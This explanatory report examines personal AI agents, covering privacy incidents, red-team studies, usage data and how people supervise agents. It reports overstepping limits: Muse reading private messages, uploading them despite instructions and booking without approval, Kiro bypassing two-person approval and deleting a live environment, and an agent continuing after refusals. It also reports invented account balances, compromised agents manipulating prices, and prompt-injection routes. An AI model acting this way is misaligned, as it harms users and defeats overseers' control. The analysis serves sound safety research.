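Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. On an Android phone, Muse read them through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that Apple provides for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

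Nobody had attacked Muse or broken Signal's encryption, which protects a message between devices but not once it appears on the screen. The dispute is over whether users had consented. One employee found that Muse had access to Android notifications by default, but Meta said that Android users have to opt in (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*). On a Mac, users have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm this in the settings. Meta also said that employees have different versions of Muse from the public, which might explain part of the dispute. But even a user who agreed to each step might not realise that they had let Muse read private messages in an app they had never connected to it.

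Sentinel is poorly suited to preventing this because it checks what leaves Muse's cloud machine, and these messages were coming in. Letting users choose which apps' notifications Muse may read would help more, so they could share the airline's and keep Signal's private.

AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) reports an accusation that Muse uploaded a Mac's messages to the cloud despite explicit instructions not to. If that is right, telling an agent to stay out of an app protects users much less than switching off its access. In November, Apple gave users more control over how agents use their data, after an Inc. Magazine columnist accused Muse of reading chats on his Mac.

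Another employee was chatting with Muse about weather and tides for fishing when it told him that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that these were someone else's balances. If they were, Muse had failed to keep users' data separate.

A member of Meta's AI team thought that Muse had made up the balances. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his explanation that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that Muse appeared to invent messages in response. He said these tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. Ma later described the messages as confirmed hallucinations but did not say who had confirmed them. Meta could provide better evidence by checking whether any Muse user had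 those two balances that day.

Invented account balances are less serious than leaked ones, but they can still do harm. A user might move money because of a false alert, or ignore a real alert after several false ones. Agents that start conversations themselves may also invent information because they have to find something to tell the user.

Muse also booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay for an employee without permission. A purchase like this should trigger an approval request. Either Muse never sent one or an earlier permission covered the booking, and Meta would need a different fix for each fault.

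Meta calls the cases "isolated incidents" and says it has dealt with many of the messages that looked like mixed-up accounts. The posts cannot show how common such errors are, because many came from a group that exists to report problems, and nobody outside Meta knows how many tasks Muse completed without trouble.

### Defences against attacks and against mistakes

None of these incidents required an attacker, but the Manus weakness that Salt Labs disclosed in September would have let a stranger take over the agent's workspace by sending an email. These reports don't show whether attacks or mistakes cause more harm overall, because researchers were looking for attacks, while employees who use an agent every day will mostly notice its mistakes.

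Google DeepMind (2026) reports that most of the events flagged by its monitoring come from agents that misread a request or went too far in carrying it out. That suggests mistakes are more common than attacks, although monitoring can miss attacks that look like ordinary work. Google has used this research to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, which helps the company respond to problems such as accidental data deletion.

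A live monitor can complement a check like Sentinel. If an agent with permission to delete files starts deleting hundreds of them, each deletion may match an existing policy, but a monitor that looks for patterns could detect the problem. It might do so only after the first fifty files are gone, which is tolerable if the user can restore them. With an email, however, detecting the problem after it has been sent is too late.

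OpenAI's read-only limit on a dot with no assigned task also protects against mistakes. At that stage the dot could not book a room by accident, though it could still show the user an invented bank balance.

The separate accounts that Manus gives each Cue agent limit the damage in another way. If the agent's wallet holds $50, a thief who takes over the agent can spend at most $50 from it. Separate accounts are less useful for tasks that depend on the user's own accounts. To rebook the cancelled flight, the agent would need the airline's email and the traveller's calendar, and sharing them would restore part of the original risk.

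### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Checking each action separately can also miss harm that comes from several actions together. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to email this week's report to the client contact in a shared document. The agent opens the document, looks up the contact, finds and exports a file, and sends it. Each step is allowed, but together they send an internal report outside the company.

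Jung and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how often agents cause harm when the user's requests are harmless. They simulated 30 services, including email, calendars, shopping, payments and healthcare, with 914 tools between them. A search program wrote 250 scenarios for each of four models. In every scenario, the agent could have completed the requests safely, but something in its surroundings could lead it to cause harm. Two other AI model instances judged the results. A scenario counted as harmful only if both agreed that real harm had occurred, that its cause was plausible and that the user had asked for nothing harmful.

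The researchers compared X-AgentRed with two earlier methods of searching for such failures, TRACE and STAC. The table shows the percentage of each method's scenarios that ended in harm.

| Model running the agent | TRACE | STAC | X-AgentRed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% |
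| Average | 2.7% | 10.5% | 19.2% |

Of X-AgentRed's 1,000 scenarios, 192 ended in harm. The program wrote the scenarios to provoke failures, so this figure does not show how often agents harm users in ordinary use. It also is not the rate of successful prompt injection, because planted text was one of twelve possible causes, which also included bad planning, misused tools and failures of human oversight.

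The measured failure rate depended heavily on the testing method. With Claude Opus 4.8, TRACE found one harmful scenario out of 250, while X-AgentRed found 19. A developer that used only TRACE might have concluded that the agent was almost safe. A low failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the testers searched.

The comparison between models is less certain. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the agents tested, but it also wrote the scenarios and simulated the services' responses. Each test ran only once, and the judges often disagreed. If one judge's verdict had been enough, X-AgentRed's rates would have been 15 to 30 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

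Testing every combination is impossible. With 914 tools, there are

914⁵ ≈ 640 trillion

possible sequences of five actions. Most make no sense, because the result of one action is of no use to the next. X-AgentRed's program identified 29,367 pairs in which one tool could prepare the way for another, or about 32 for each tool. If every tool had exactly 32 possible successors, there would still be

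914 × 32⁴ ≈ 960 million

five-step sequences. Developers therefore also need rules that hold for any sequence, such as the limit on external communication that Parkinson and colleagues propose.

### Whether each extra service adds danger

In the earlier count, the number of routes from planted text to a harmful action grew quickly as more services were connected. At first glance, X-AgentRed's results also seem to show harm rising with the number of services. Its scenarios used five services on average and ended in harm 19.2% of the time, compared with 2.7 services and 10.5% for STAC's scenarios, and 1.9 services and 2.7% for TRACE's.

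But the three methods also differ in how they write scenarios and how many actions the agent takes, so the number of services may not be the cause. In X-AgentRed's own results, longer planned sequences did not consistently lead to more harm. Jung and colleagues suggest that every extra step also gives the agent's safety checks another chance to detect a problem.

A better test would give the same agent the same tasks with two, five, ten and thirty services connected, and change nothing else. Finding a free evening, for example, requires only the calendar. If the agent leaked more data during that task when health records and a bank account were also connected, the extra access would be the likely cause. If it leaked the same amount, the case for narrow agents would be weaker, although a successful attack on the agent with thirty services could still do more damage.

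### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that one attempt works | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 33% | 98% |
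| 1% | 63% | more than 99.9% |

This is why Willison was not satisfied when all 720 test attacks on Anthropic's coding agent failed. The result is good evidence that a single attack of the kind tested rarely works. But if the true success rate were 0.4%, there would still be about a 6% chance of all 720 attacks failing, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once.

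Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from failures and a company that notices the first attempts can block the rest. A useful measurement would report the success rate for one attempt and for a long series in which the attacker adapts. It would also state whether the test included the whole product. A model that obeys one in a hundred planted instructions may cause fewer losses than a more resistant model with no other check, if a program like Sentinel stops most of the resulting actions.

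Attackers can also send one message to many people. If an attacker could email 10 million Muse users, a message that worked on one in a thousand would have 10,000 victims. Someone who found such a weakness could instead report it to Meta, which pays up to $300,000 for reports of security flaws, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Making $30 from each of the 10,000 victims would match the highest reward. But sending that many emails would make the attack easier to notice, so Meta might fix the flaw before most people's agents had read the message.

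### Who pays when an agent fails

Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and under its terms of service they are responsible for what the agent does. Mark Zuckerberg has cited Muse's protections when dismissing calls for industry-wide safety standards. Paul reports that Zuckerberg argues companies already have reason to build safe products, because they want to earn customers' trust and avoid legal risk.

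Meta has some reason to protect users' trust, since Muse can't do much for people until they connect their accounts. Legal risk gives it a weaker reason to make access safe if its terms leave the user to pay for an unwanted booking. A company that had to refund such purchases would have more reason to make permissions narrow by default, even if that led to more approval requests and fewer sales. But terms of service do not settle every legal claim, and a court or regulator might still hold the company responsible for a leak.

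Other companies also have to deal with an agent's mistakes, and some refuse to take the risk. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has said that the bank will not let agents enter customers' accounts and act for them. This protects customers from an agent that misreads an instruction to move money, but it also blocks an agent that would only check whether a refund had arrived. Ma reports that the network upgrades companies need to block agents may be contributing to a recent surge in outages, so people who have never used an agent may already be affected.

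## What people hand over to agents

About 2% of the requests that early users made to the agent in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, concerned investments and banking, and most of those were for summaries of investment information. JPMorgan Chase's refusal to admit agents would therefore have affected few of these users. The figures come from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang and colleagues, 2025), the first large field study of a general-purpose agent. Most of Yang's co-authors work for Perplexity, which supplied the data and has an interest in showing that its product is useful.

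### How the Comet study counted requests

The study covers people who used Comet on a computer between 9 July and 22 October 2025. It measured overall adoption from records of millions of users and hundreds of millions of requests. To find out what people delegated, it classified every request made to the agent by a random sample of 100,000 of its users.

A request counted as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email program, through a connector. A request for cheap flights to Boston counted if the agent opened a travel site and filled in the dates, but not if Comet answered with an ordinary web search. Comet's software decides when to start the agent. In Perplexity's tests, about one in ten of its browser takeovers were unnecessary, and it missed about one in ten of the requests that needed one.

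The researchers left out business accounts, private browsing and anyone who had refused to let Perplexity train its models on their data. This probably removed some of the most cautious users and the most sensitive requests.

They then grouped similar requests automatically and revised the groups by hand, which produced six topics, 25 subtopics and 90 tasks. For example, a request to unsubscribe from frequent promotional emails belongs to the productivity topic and the email subtopic, and includes two tasks, searching emails and unsubscribing. Finally, a language model sorted the requests into these categories. Its labels matched those in a hand-labelled set of 1,000 requests 89% of the time for topics and 83% for subtopics. The human labellers had disagreed on 370 of those requests, so small differences between categories mean little.

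### Who used the agent

Perplexity first offered Comet to subscribers paying $200 a month and to some people on a waiting list. This group made up 4% of Comet's users by late October but sent 19% of the agentic requests. On average, they sent nine times as many requests per person as users who got access at the general release on 2 October. But they had had access for about five times as long, so they probably sent less than twice as many per day.

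Use was higher in countries with higher incomes and more years of schooling. People in digital technology made up 28% of those who tried the agent, the largest share of any occupation, but they were already 26% of Comet's users, so their large share mostly reflects who installed the browser. Marketing staff and entrepreneurs accounted for a much larger share of the agent's use than of its users. When Perplexity surveyed some early users in November 2025, the typical respondent was a man of 35 or older with a full-time job in technology.

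### What Comet's users asked for

| Topic | Share of agentic requests | Largest subtopic, with its share of all requests |
|---|---:|---|
| Productivity | 36.2% | Editing documents and forms (7.8%) |
| Learning and research | 20.8% | Courses (12.9%) |
| Media and entertainment | 15.8% | Social media and messaging (6.7%) |
| Shopping | 10.0% | Goods (8.9%) |
| Jobs and careers | 7.1% | Professional networking (3.6%) |
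| Travel | 6.7% | Flights and other transport (2.7%) |
| Other | 3.4% | |

Productivity and learning together accounted for 57% of requests. Personal use made up 55% of requests, professional use 30% and education 16% (figures are rounded). The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9% of all requests and nearly half of the educational ones. Perplexity had opened Comet to university students in September and promoted it on campuses, so a study of another product or time of year might find much less homework.

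Yang and colleagues also found that people usually followed a request with another on the same topic, and were most likely to change topic after a travel request. Travel and entertainment made up a smaller share of all requests than of users' first requests, while productivity, learning and career tasks made up a larger share. The researchers interpret this as a move towards more demanding work.

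However, the comparison does not prove that anyone changed their habits. Suppose one person asks about a holiday once and never returns, while another asks for help with spreadsheets nine times. Travel makes up half of their first requests but only a tenth of all their requests, although neither changed habits. Following the same people from month to month would separate a real change from this effect, but the Comet data cover only fifteen weeks.

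### The same request to a chatbot and an agent

Perplexity released a more autonomous agent, Computer, in February 2026. The user describes a result, such as a report, and Computer browses, runs code, creates files and uses connected services until the result is complete. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), a second study by Yang with colleagues at Perplexity, compares Computer with Perplexity Search, which answers questions and cites its sources.

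People give the two products different tasks, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The researchers therefore looked for people who had started a session in each with nearly the same words. They used software to score how similar the texts were and kept pairs that scored above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The texts in these pairs differed in little more than spacing and punctuation. From these they drew 10,000 pairs, written by 8,357 people between late February and late May 2026.

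Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. Some very long jobs raise Computer's average, but its median of 9 minutes is still far above Search's median of 14 seconds.

Each pair of sessions comes from one person making the same opening request, so the gap can't come from Computer attracting more ambitious people or harder questions. But the matching doesn't explain why people asked twice. Someone might ask Search for a moving budget, get advice when they wanted a spreadsheet, and paste the same words into Computer. If many pairs arose this way, they over-represent tasks that suit an agent. The researchers also excluded sessions in which Computer only answered the question without running code, making a file or taking some similar action, so 26 minutes is not the average for all Computer sessions.

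A longer session is not necessarily a better one. Users showed clear dissatisfaction in their next message after 1.3% of Computer's responses and 2.9% of Search's. This is some evidence about quality, but the measure leaves out people who gave up without writing again.

The researchers also classified 15,507 follow-up messages from 1,000 of the pairs.

| Follow-up message | Search | Computer |
|---|---:|---:|
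| Asks about the existing result | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Starts a new part of the task | 17.0% | 16.5% |
| Asks for an addition to the result | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Asks for a revision | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| Checks the result | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Confirms, retries or asks for another format | 11.6% | 9.9% |

The paper describes this as a shift towards "higher-order work such as verification and extension". The shift is in that direction, but it is small. Per hundred follow-ups, Computer's users sent about two more requests for additions and one more check than Search's users. Both groups spent about the same share of the conversation steering the work.

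The study's best-known claim is that Computer cut the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36, but nobody timed people doing these tasks. The 36 minutes consist of Computer's 26 and an assumed ten for writing the request and reviewing the result. The 269 minutes come from assigning a time to each step Computer took, such as fifteen minutes for writing a new file, and assuming that a person with Search would take the same steps. A language model that saw only the requests estimated 227 minutes instead. The saving is probably real for long tasks, but its size depends heavily on the assumptions.

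### Why short tasks stay with the user

The same paper offers a simple model of when delegation is worthwhile. Giving an agent a task has a fixed cost, because the user has to explain it properly and check the result. After that, each step costs the user little. A chatbot takes less explaining, but the user has to carry out every step. If *f* is the fixed cost and *m* the cost per step, the agent becomes the better choice once the number of steps exceeds

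(*f*_agent − *f*_chatbot) / (*m*_chatbot − *m*_agent).

Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to brief and check, plus half a minute per step, while a chatbot takes one minute, plus two and a half minutes per step. The agent has nine more minutes of fixed time but saves two minutes per step, so it is faster for tasks with more than 9 / 2 = 4.5 steps. A four-step task takes 12 minutes with the agent and 11 with the chatbot, but a ten-step task takes 15 minutes with the agent and 26 with the chatbot.

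Riskier tasks need more checking. If the user spends twenty minutes on briefing and review instead of ten, the threshold for handing over a task rises to 9.5 steps. People may therefore do a short but important task themselves, such as paying a large bill, even if they believe the agent would do it correctly.

### Other agents

OpenAI's evidence is about Codex, which began as a programming tool and now also handles documents, data and other office work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users on business accounts. Yet Codex produced 16.5% of all the output that individual users got from the two products.

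Almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex each week. These employees have no usage limits, know the product well and can learn from one another, so their use may show what happens without the usual obstacles, but they also work for the company that makes Codex. All these figures predate Dots by more than three months.

Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classifies 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Cowork, an agent for office work. A third involved business processes, such as collecting scattered updates into one report or reconciling spreadsheets, and 16.4% involved writing and presentations. About 5% were personal, but the sample came from organisations, so this figure does not show how much people use agents for personal tasks in general.

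For Microsoft, the closest evidence is about Copilot Chat, a chatbot for businesses. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that people use it in similar ways to ChatGPT, where advice, information and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations. How people use a chatbot is a poor guide to what they would let a Microsoft agent do for them.

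OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, so no company holds a complete record of their tasks. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 in which people described using it. For each post, the model identified what mattered to the writer and whether the writer got it. Writers got what they wanted in 67.7% of posts about how well OpenClaw did a task, 34.7% of posts about its demands on money or other resources, and 10.7% of posts about its risks. People tend to write about risk after something has gone wrong, so the last figure is not a failure rate. The posts do show that users care about the money and other resources an agent uses and the access it has, as well as the finished work.

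These products attract different customers, so it is unsafe to treat any one as typical. Productivity was the largest topic on Comet, and business processes were the largest on Cowork. The most common use of Muse was shopping, from which Meta plans to earn fees.

### Research or action

Comet's task records are the most detailed evidence of how often an agent does more than find information. One request can include several tasks, so the percentages in a row of this table may not add up to 100.

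| Subtopic | Requests that included a search | Requests that included a step affecting others |
|---|---:|---|
| Flights and other transport | 93% | Booking, 9.5% |
| Lodging | 93% | Booking, 5.5% |
| Restaurants | 74% | Booking, 25% |
| Goods | 72% | Buying, under 5% |
| Email | 49% | Sending, 9.6% |
| Professional networking | 54% | Sending a message or connection request, 31% |
| Job search | 57% | Completing an application, 66% |

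People often let agents search for flights but seldom let them book one. They are much more willing to let agents complete job applications, perhaps because applications are tedious and a poor one costs no money.

Adding up the study's figures shows that purchases, bookings and share trades together appeared in at most 1.3% of all agentic requests. In about 3% of requests the agent sent an email, a direct message or a connection request, and in 2.3% it completed job applications. It created or edited a document or form in 6.6% and changed account settings or profiles in 4.3%. Searching and summarising accounted for six of the ten most common tasks.

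People mainly used Comet's agent to find information and to work on their own documents and accounts, and much less to deal with anyone else. The study left out questions that Comet answered without its agent, so finding information made up an even larger share of their use of Comet as a whole.

Later products partly fit this pattern. Research and analysis was the largest category for Computer, at 25.8% of requests, followed by creating documents and other files, at 18.6%. Cowork's users also mostly produced reports, slides and spreadsheets. These are actions in the sense that the agent makes something, but unlike a non-refundable booking, a bad slide deck can stay on the user's computer until someone corrects it.

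Purchases by agents may have become more common since 2025, now that Muse and ChatGPT can complete them. But HUMAN Security's October data suggest that agents still browse far more than they buy. The data count page requests, which exaggerates the difference because one purchase can take many requests.

### A few services or many

People used Comet's agent on a wide range of sites, but much of that use was on just a few. Google's document tools accounted for 12% of requests, email services 11%, LinkedIn 9%, YouTube 7% and Amazon 3.5%. Together these five accounted for 43% of requests, and the top sixteen for 64%. Amazon later sued Perplexity to keep the agent off its site.

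Concentration varied by subject. Five sites received 97% of music requests but only 28% of requests about managing accounts, since people have accounts with many different companies. Connectors for the biggest services would therefore cover most music requests but miss most account requests.

These totals combine everyone's use, so they don't show how many services each person uses the agent for. If every student used it only for Coursera and every recruiter only for LinkedIn, the agent would look general even though each person used it narrowly. Users tend to stay on one topic from one request to the next, which suggests that individual use is narrow, at least in the short run.

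The data also include almost no tasks that, like the cancelled flight, need several services. The version of Comet in the study worked in one web environment at a time, and the researchers dropped the rare requests that triggered more than one call to the browser or a connector. Computer can combine services, but only 7.9% of its matched sessions used a connector (23% in finance). *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, finds that earlier research offers little evidence on which environments agents enter.

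On present evidence, most people use a general agent for a few services, and its uses are broad largely because different people choose different services. This pattern could change quickly with products such as Dots, which look for work across a user's apps. It also matters for security, because a user may link ten accounts but regularly need the agent in only two.

### What people say they would allow

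The results of surveys about money vary widely with the question asked. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had requested. The figure was 65% among baby boomers and 34% among millennials, but 47% among the younger Generation Z.

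*Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that only 23% of the 2,065 American consumers Visa surveyed trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, but 61% said they would trust Visa to manage an agent's transactions. Visa wants to process those payments, so the second figure deserves some caution. Still, people may well care who is responsible for a payment and refunds it if it goes wrong. Accenture found that one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval, according to *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026).

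*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 situations in nine areas of life. Many were happy for AI to do a large part of a task if a person kept oversight or the final decision. They wanted more automation where they trusted the AI, had used it for that task before or expected to save money, and less where they feared losing something personally fulfilling. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a small study of agents that choose energy tariffs, every participant initially wanted an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some expected to give it more independence as they came to trust it. Participants were also wary of an agent provided by an energy supplier, which has its own interests.

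Health and email are harder to compare with money. Most people who use AI shopping assistants check the recommendations, especially for expensive or health-related purchases, according to *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026). Comet's topic list has no health category, so its data cannot show whether people act on that caution. Healthcare and life sciences made up 6.8% of requests to Computer, but that figure would include researchers summarising drug trials as well as patients.

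Nearly a third of Comet's email requests involved deleting messages or unsubscribing, and another third involved writing or editing messages, but fewer than a tenth involved sending them. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) suggests that trust in an agent may vary with a task's privacy, its stakes and whether anyone can undo it. These factors can conflict in email, because searching an inbox exposes private messages but changes nothing, while sending a short reply may reveal little but be impossible to undo.

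### Willingness and use

Up to half of SEON's survey respondents might accept an agent using their card, while purchases, bookings and trades appeared in at most 1.3% of Comet's requests. This gap doesn't show that people buy through agents less than they say they would, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of requests. If every user made a hundred requests and bought one thing, purchases would be 1% of requests even though everyone had let the agent buy. A fair comparison needs the share of users who have ever let an agent pay, and how much it paid.

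Surveys can also overstate use. In SEON's survey, 68% of respondents said they used an AI agent every week for a personal task. Among all American adults, that share would be well over 150 million people, many times the number who had set up Muse by October. Many respondents were probably thinking of chatbots.

Some people who are willing to use agents may find them hard to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) gave 31 people typical tasks to do with Manus and Operator, an early OpenAI agent. The participants were generally impressed but ran into serious problems, partly because the agents' abilities did not match the participants' expectations. Newer agents may be easier to use.

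Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, reports that people with more AI experience, and people under more pressure, are ready to hand over control first. But people who already trust AI are also more likely to try it, so these results don't show that using an agent would change a reluctant person's mind. A company could test this by giving a free trial to a random group of its reluctant customers and asking all of them the same questions before and after.

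### How to tell whether one agent replaces several assistants

People used Perplexity Search more when they adopted Computer, so a growing number of agent users does not show that narrow assistants are losing theirs. In a comparison of 61,913 adopters with 61,786 similar people who had not adopted Computer, adoption was associated with about one extra Search request per day. Yang, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, suggests that Computer saves people time, which they then spend on shorter tasks that suit Search. Alternatively, people may start using Computer when a busy period begins, and would have searched more anyway.

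Researchers would have to follow the same people across products to tell whether a general agent replaces specialized assistants. Suppose someone uses a shop's assistant, a calendar assistant and a bank's chatbot a total of twenty times a month, then adopts a general agent. If they now use the three assistants only five times and the agent does the other fifteen tasks, it has replaced most of that use. It has replaced none of it if they still use the assistants twenty times and give the agent thirty new tasks. The agent's own records wouldn't show which had happened, because they don't include the person's use of other assistants.

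It would also help to know how many services each person uses through the agent in a month, and what share of tasks need two or more of them. Someone who asks one agent to edit documents and also to find music has replaced two assistants at most, but someone who asks it to move a meeting, change a train ticket and warn a colleague in one request is using it for something separate assistants can't do on their own.

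One way to collect such evidence is to use the staggered release of OpenAI's Dots, which Pro subscribers in the United States had about two months before those in most of Europe. Airlines, shops and banks with customers in both places could check whether use of their own assistants fell first among American customers who had a dot. They would need those customers' permission to link the records, and would have to account for Muse, which many of them could already use.

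## How closely people supervise their agents

People who give an agent more tasks may have to answer more approval requests, and they read requests less carefully when they get them often. An agent that seldom asks is less tiring to supervise but makes more decisions unchecked. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Meta's executives worry that people who must approve every small action will start approving without thinking. Muse therefore asks about more sensitive actions and goes ahead with low-risk ones that the user has already authorised.

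Researchers call this loss of attention "approval fatigue". In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust. Refusing requests does not always stop the agent, as one interviewee found when it carried on with another approach after several refusals.

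Some users stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the agent asked for approval but gave the user too little information, for example by naming a setup script without showing what the script would do.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to ask for permission constantly or to leave the decision to a language model that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any of them in advance. OpenAI has since given some accounts an "always allow" option.

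### Programmers and Claude Code

The largest body of evidence on how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, many of them with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

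Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though people who reach 750 sessions within five months are unusual and may have wanted a more independent agent from the start. Claude Code also asks about every action by default, so some users may simply have found the setting they preferred. An interruption doesn't always mean someone caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in 17% of cases they did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

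The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Programmers can supervise an agent more easily than most people can, because they can run the code it writes and see whether it works. Someone whose agent has picked an insurance policy may have to repeat much of the search to find out whether it chose well. Anthropic accepts that supervision may develop differently in such fields. The data also predate Muse and Dots.

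### Whether people notice that something is wrong

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, the agent helped choose transport for a trip but inflated a competitor's price to make a favoured company look better. Each person did three tasks, and the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

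Only 8.6% of people who saw one warning at the start answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent produced something suspicious. Before the experiment, about three quarters of participants were confident they could spot problems with AI. Technical experts did no better than others, and with the single warning they did slightly worse (6.8% against 9.6%). The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. If the smaller sizes are right, the difference between the reminder and alert groups is only three people.

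Supervising an agent can help people avoid manipulation online. In Tang, Chen and colleagues' *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people dealt with manipulative web pages, either alone or while supervising an agent. Supervisors did better on 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation, worse on two, and the same on four, which everyone avoided. When harmful settings were already selected, 80% of supervisors avoided them, compared with 33% of people working alone, though each percentage is based on about a dozen people.

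But supervisors often escaped the trap without recognising it, by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. They also paid less attention to the rest of the page. One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people could describe supervising AI less carefully but might not recognise it while it was happening.

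### Do people set the permissions they want?

The most relevant experiment for personal agents is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, errands and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

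People in one group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that the user had not requested. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| How the group decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval requests per person | Total time per person |
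|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviewed actions first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User set rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They had individually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

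It is unclear why they approved so much. People who chose "never" received no requests in that category, so those who did receive them may have been more permissive to begin with. This cannot fully explain it, because the agent read private messages for 54% of the whole group, compared with 35% of those who approved every action. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

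Participants had also said beforehand which actions they wanted the agent to take, ask about or avoid. In the two groups that didn't write their own rules, the results matched about three quarters of these preferences. The match was no better in the group that did write rules, yet all three groups felt in control.

Nothing real was at stake, and some people may have welcomed the extra actions. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight. Yan also added people to the group with rules after the initial random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group differed reliably only from the people who approved every action.

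### Permission that outlasts its purpose

Permission that is sensible for one task can become dangerous when the agent moves on to another. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In 44 of the incidents, permission given for one purpose came to cover broader activities.

In December 2025, Amazon's programming agent, Kiro, took on a bug fix and inherited the elevated access that an engineer at Amazon's cloud business had for their own job. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but this access let Kiro bypass that rule. Kiro then deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The access had been reasonable for an engineer whose changes a colleague would check, but it was too broad for an agent that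 could act without that check.

Similarly, if the traveller with the cancelled flight chose "always allow" for an urgent rebooking, that permission could still be active months later, when the agent is planning a holiday.

The incidents come from two public databases, and none is later than June 2026. They show that authority can spread this way, but not how often it does.

### Better requests, and fewer of them

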